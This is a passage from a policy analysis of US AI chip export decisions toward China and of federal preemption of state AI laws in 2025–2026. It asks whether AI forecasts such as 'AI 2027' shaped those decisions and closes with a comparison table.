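By early December Congress had passed neither. Democrats had won control of both houses for the following year, and proposals ranged from incident reports and independent evaluations to Bernie Sanders's bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* found no clear consensus on which could become law. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits of frontier developers, said she was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had begun passing their own laws.

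## Chip exports and state AI laws: did either work move a decision?

Throughout 2025 and 2026, officials argued over whether American companies could sell advanced AI chips to China and whether states could regulate AI developers. Officials, companies and legislators had taken positions in both disputes before April 2025, which makes it easier to see who changed their minds afterwards and why.

### The changes of direction on chips

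The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule set a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips and controlled the export of model weights. The rule came out three months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and "diffusion" in its name meant the spread of AI between countries, not through an economy.

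The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The administration said the rule would burden companies and hold back innovation. It was less consistent about the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It blocked sales in April and agreed to allow them in July.

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers a much better chip, the H200. A Commerce Department rule in January replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sent to American customers, independent laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and chips passing through the country on their way to China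 faced a 25% tariff.

By 11 May 2026, the department had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips. The two companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). None had shipped by then, and deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. But Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

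The administration tightened the rules again that month. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to those four countries and Brazil, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

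By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three more restrictions to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track where chips go, and the Match Act would limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. Reports differed on how long the ban on the most advanced chips would last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described it as permanent in the revised draft, while *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gave a minimum of 18 months. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

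### Why the length of the race matters

Selling chips to a rival gives it more computing power within months. Over several years, the sale also takes revenue from the rival's own chipmakers and keeps its programmers used to American products. An official who expects the contest to end soon will care mostly about the added computing power, while one who expects it to last for decades may care more about the long-term effects.

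In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, told the House committee on China that all Chinese organisations together owned about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google (Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). In "AI 2027", AI systems work as researchers and run on chips, so if American sales doubled the Chinese total in a year, China could run twice as many of these researchers just as research became decisive. Any damage the sales did to Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, would come too late to help the United States. Denying China the chips might also lengthen the American lead and give the scenario's Oversight Committee more than two months to spend on safety.

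If AI spreads over decades, the same sale looks less dangerous. Chinese hospitals and factories would need years to make good use of better models, and no single year would decide the outcome. If Huawei lost much of its home market to Nvidia, it would have less money for research throughout that time and might never become a serious competitor abroad.

Sriram Krishnan made a similar argument while he was still at the White House, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He said the race covered chips, models and applications, and that winning meant having most of the world use American versions of all three. "The metric is market share," he said. He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the pieces of text that models process, although nobody has a good count for Chinese systems. He thought sales to China helped because they took revenue from companies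 such as Huawei and slowed their technical progress.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said at the same event that American chips, even older ones, would help China improve its models and so reduce the United States' market share. This is a good objection because it uses Krishnan's definition of the race. American developers lose a customer when a company in Brazil chooses a cheap Chinese model, even if that model was trained on Nvidia chips. Axios also pointed out that it was inconsistent for the government to take a share of the chipmakers' export revenue while saying that more revenue helped companies advance faster.

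Someone who expects a long contest could therefore still oppose selling chips to China. China would also use the chips to run AI in its own factories, and a long contest gives limits on chipmaking equipment more time to hold Huawei back. Beijing's import restrictions suggest that Chinese officials agreed with Krishnan that buying from Nvidia would hurt Huawei, but a sale that Beijing blocks takes no revenue from Huawei.

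Derek Thompson wrote that he could understand treating AI as "normal" and letting Nvidia export powerful chips to China. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this in their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they do not recommend selling. They call export controls "a modest intervention" because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to protect a lead in innovation, and they say reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. Their original essay, "AI as Normal Technology", was more critical, listing hardware controls among the nonproliferation measures it opposed.

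Their remaining objection, which they also make to limits on releasing models, is that the public is only months behind the frontier, so the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Mahmood gives evidence for a similar point but draws a different conclusion. He estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones and thinks they stay that close partly through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic reported distillation attacks that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Limits on chips do not stop this copying, though a company still needs chips to train on what it has copied.

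A supporter of export controls could reply that the controls are mainly meant to hold back China's army and industry, and might do so even if criminals everywhere could get a capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their original essay, so their argument applies less to this goal. An official could cite them to argue that export controls are weak protection against misuse, but not to argue that America should sell H200s to China.

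### What changed the chip decisions

Officials gave a reason for the H200 decision that was close to Krishnan's. Jeffrey Kessler, who was in charge of export controls, said that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Kessler's statement parallels the case for a long contest over adoption, but it does not mention "AI as Normal Technology". During Trump's first term, Michael Kratsios had formed similar views about competing with Huawei.

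Company lobbying and relations with China explain the decision better. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had spent months arguing that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers, and he had become close to Trump. Trump announced the change after meeting Xi Jinping. A few weeks earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort, backed by the White House, to keep the Gain AI Act out of the defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measure would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

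The administration loosened limits on chip exports about six months after Vance said he had read "AI 2027". One would expect tighter limits if the scenario had persuaded the White House that a short race was under way. In November 2026, Vance joined Trump in pressing Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang, according to Lau and colleagues. This does not show what Vance thought of the H200 sales, but it gives no sign that the scenario had turned him against them.

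The November 2026 rule changed the position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power did not fall under its rules. It now said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Its announcement attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the law firm WilmerHale took as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

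Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped China get restricted chips.

The scandal probably sped up the rule more than it inspired it. The problem of rented computing power was years old, and officials could hardly have written 132 pages of regulations in two and a half weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were needed, so the administration had not given up selling chips to China altogether.

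Congress moved further. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that supporters of tighter controls had been losing for two years, until the scandal made Nvidia, their most effective opponent, the clearest example of why controls were needed. Republican leaders also had a reason to act before Democrats took over both chambers in January. Neither explanation depends on anyone having read a forecast such as "AI 2027".

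Some people who favoured a harder line on China did credit forecasters. Mahmood told the House committee that "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 work, had foreseen the importance of security and of China as an AI adversary. He used this to argue that the government needed small expert offices to anticipate such problems, and suggested that Congress might give CAISI $50–100 million a year. He also warned that Beijing might gather its computing power and best researchers into one national effort, as it does in "AI 2027", but he based this warning on evidence about Chinese subsidies and state ownership. His testimony shows that a forecast about AGI could be useful in an argument before Congress, though he credited "Situational Awareness" rather than "AI 2027".

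### The moratorium and the argument for one national rule

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a moratorium in May 2024, before "AI as Normal Technology" was published, so the idea cannot have come from that paper.

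The best explanation for its defeat is that politicians in both parties wanted states to keep their powers. Several Republican governors wrote to the Senate's Republican leader about the bill four days before the vote. In September, parents of children harmed after talking to chatbots attended a hearing on whether Congress should override state AI laws (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, also objected there that a broad preemption law could stop people from suing AI companies under negligence and product liability law, which comes mostly from state courts.

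The hearing's chairman, Darrell Issa of California, wanted the kind of "light touch" that he said had helped America lead the internet revolution. He entered Trump's AI Action Plan and Vance's Paris speech into the record. Both show the administration's existing position, and Vance gave the speech before either work appeared.

Thierer (2025) told the same subcommittee that Congress should preempt state regulation of frontier models and their developers. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, including nearly 50 in California and more than 130 in New York. He thought companies would have to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, which would let California or New York set national policy. He also argued that state officials lacked the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge the safety of frontier models. He wanted CAISI to do this work, with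 more money and authority if necessary.

Thierer's moratorium would still let states enforce general laws against fraud and discrimination, and make their own rules for AI in policing, schools and elections. Congress could add "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend transparency, but Thierer names neither them nor "AI 2027" in his statement. For the claim about classified intelligence, he cites a June 2024 article by Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein that called on Congress to preempt state AI safety laws.

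Either work could be used to argue for or against federal preemption of state AI laws. "AI 2027" supports the case for federal expertise, because its most dangerous systems raise questions of espionage and war that no state government could handle. But the scenario also lists preemption among the favours the White House could do for OpenBrain. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI rules that fit particular uses, which could favour national regulators with experience in each industry. They also want many institutions to build resilience, and states run or oversee many of the schools and hospitals that would need it.

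Thierer's best political evidence was that Democratic governors shared his worry about a patchwork of state laws. He quoted Ned Lamont of Connecticut, who was concerned about "every state going out and doing their own thing". In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked Lamont to veto a broad AI bill on those grounds, but he signed it. He may still have disliked a patchwork but preferred a Connecticut law to none.

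### The December 2025 order

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to try to achieve part of what the Senate had rejected. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some funding under BEAD, a federal broadband programme, from states with "onerous" AI laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

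Trump had given his reason in July, months before he signed the order. He did not want one state to set the rules for everyone, and he called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". The industry wanted the same thing. No official is known to have cited "AI as Normal Technology" as a reason for the order. In a post that summer, David Sacks denied that AI was taking off towards superintelligence. This shows that the White House had little fear of leaving frontier models unregulated in the meantime, but it does not explain why the White House went after state laws.

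The industry's argument was mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depended on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably question those assumptions, since their essay gives many reasons for slow adoption that are unrelated to state law.

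The order and related federal action may have had some effect in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's AI law. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to disclose when they use AI. But Polis had criticised the original law when he signed it in 2024, so federal pressure was at most one reason for the change.

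### The Great American AI Act

Two days after Trump signed the June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would oversee the most capable models, and in exchange states would give up, for three years, the power to regulate AI development.

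The draft would establish CAISI in law with $100 million a year and require companies to publish information about their safety practices. CAISI would also license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one for regular audits, twice a year according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The auditor would check whether a company was following its own safety policy and whether that policy was good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

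A company could follow a weak policy perfectly and still fail the audit. The draft did not require companies to act on the auditor's advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the bill as introduced would. Depending on how it worked, such a requirement might have given someone the power to stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4. In "AI 2027", nobody outside the company and the Oversight Committee has that power.

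Supporters of AI safety disagreed about whether the audits were worth three years of preemption. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought building federal oversight quickly mattered more than waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

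Whether three years seems long depends partly on one's forecast. In "AI 2027", the Oversight Committee votes about two and a half years after the scenario's publication, so a state that had given up its powers at publication would get them back too late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, which would make three years a short delay. Someone who believed "AI 2027" might still accept the trade if strong federal audits started soon and no state could provide anything comparable.

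House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections. Some senior Republicans thought its preemption was too narrow. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

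After Democrats won the election, Trahan proposed changing the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He still hoped to pass the summer bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), arguing, as usual, that federal standards would help America keep its lead. The election explains the timing of both efforts, because Obernolte had a better chance of getting the kind of preemption he wanted from the outgoing Congress, and Trahan from the new one.

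One of Trahan's changes is much closer to "AI 2027". According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It came seven weeks after Kokotajlo warned the Senate about automated research, which makes it a more plausible case of influence than any of the chip decisions. But the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, had already covered models that could greatly speed up AI research, and Anthropic had warned that month that such systems might be closer than many people believed. Trahan could have taken the idea from any of these sources, and nothing on record shows that she took it from Kokotajlo.

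Interest in the subject had also spread beyond the bill's sponsors. In November, George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which planned to investigate AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. Ten months earlier, Whitesides had asked Kratsios about AI that improves itself. Moran had also raised the subject at the China hearing in 2025, but neither man mentioned "AI 2027" in his question.

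### California, New York and Illinois

While Congress argued about preemption, three large states passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires audits of whether a company follows its own policy.

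The first two laws grew out of earlier proposals. Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 53, had written a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their draft report in March 2025 recommended more transparency. Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 that July, late enough for "AI 2027" or "AI as Normal Technology" to have influenced him, but his earlier bill and the experts' advice are enough to explain the change. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, also before either work appeared. Illinois acted later and could build on both laws.

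Legislators in all three states may have mentioned one of the works in a committee or on the floor, but no such mention is established. A mention would show that the work affected a decision only if the legislator also said it had changed a vote or a provision. The works are more likely to have influenced Illinois's audit requirement than the original California and New York proposals, because both works had been public for about a year by then. But independent auditing was already a familiar idea in AI policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as something both sides of the debate can accept.

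### The decisions compared

In the table, "none known" means that no official is known to have cited either work in connection with the decision.

| Decision | Position before | Reason officials gave | Named use of either work | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | Worldwide chip licensing, adopted in January | The rule would burden companies and hold back innovation | None known | New administration and industry objections |
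| State-law moratorium removed, July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the tax and spending bill | States should keep the power to protect their residents | None known | Federalism |
| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Presumption of denial | Controlled sales would strengthen American technology | None known | Nvidia's lobbying and trade talks with China |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Trump already wanted one federal standard | States should not set conflicting rules | None known | Industry pressure and the failed moratorium |
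| State frontier-safety laws, 2025–2026 | Earlier California bill vetoed; New York bill already introduced | The public needs to know about serious risks | Not established | Earlier bills and expert advice |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No federal audit requirement | National standards would protect the American lead | None known | State laws and industry demand for one set of rules |
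| Executive order on frontier models, June 2026 | Voluntary testing by CAISI | Advanced AI raised new national security concerns | None in the order | Claude Mythos Preview |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary government testing | Companies should police themselves | None known | The Hugging Face attack and public concern before the election |
| Rule on rented computing power, November 2026 | BIS had said such services fell outside its rules | Companies were getting around existing controls | None known | Chip diversion and the Nvidia scandal |
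| Chip bills added to the defence bill, December 2026; not yet passed | Congress dropped the Gain AI Act in 2025 | China should not get advanced chips or the equipment to make them | None known | The Nvidia scandal and the coming change of control in Congress |
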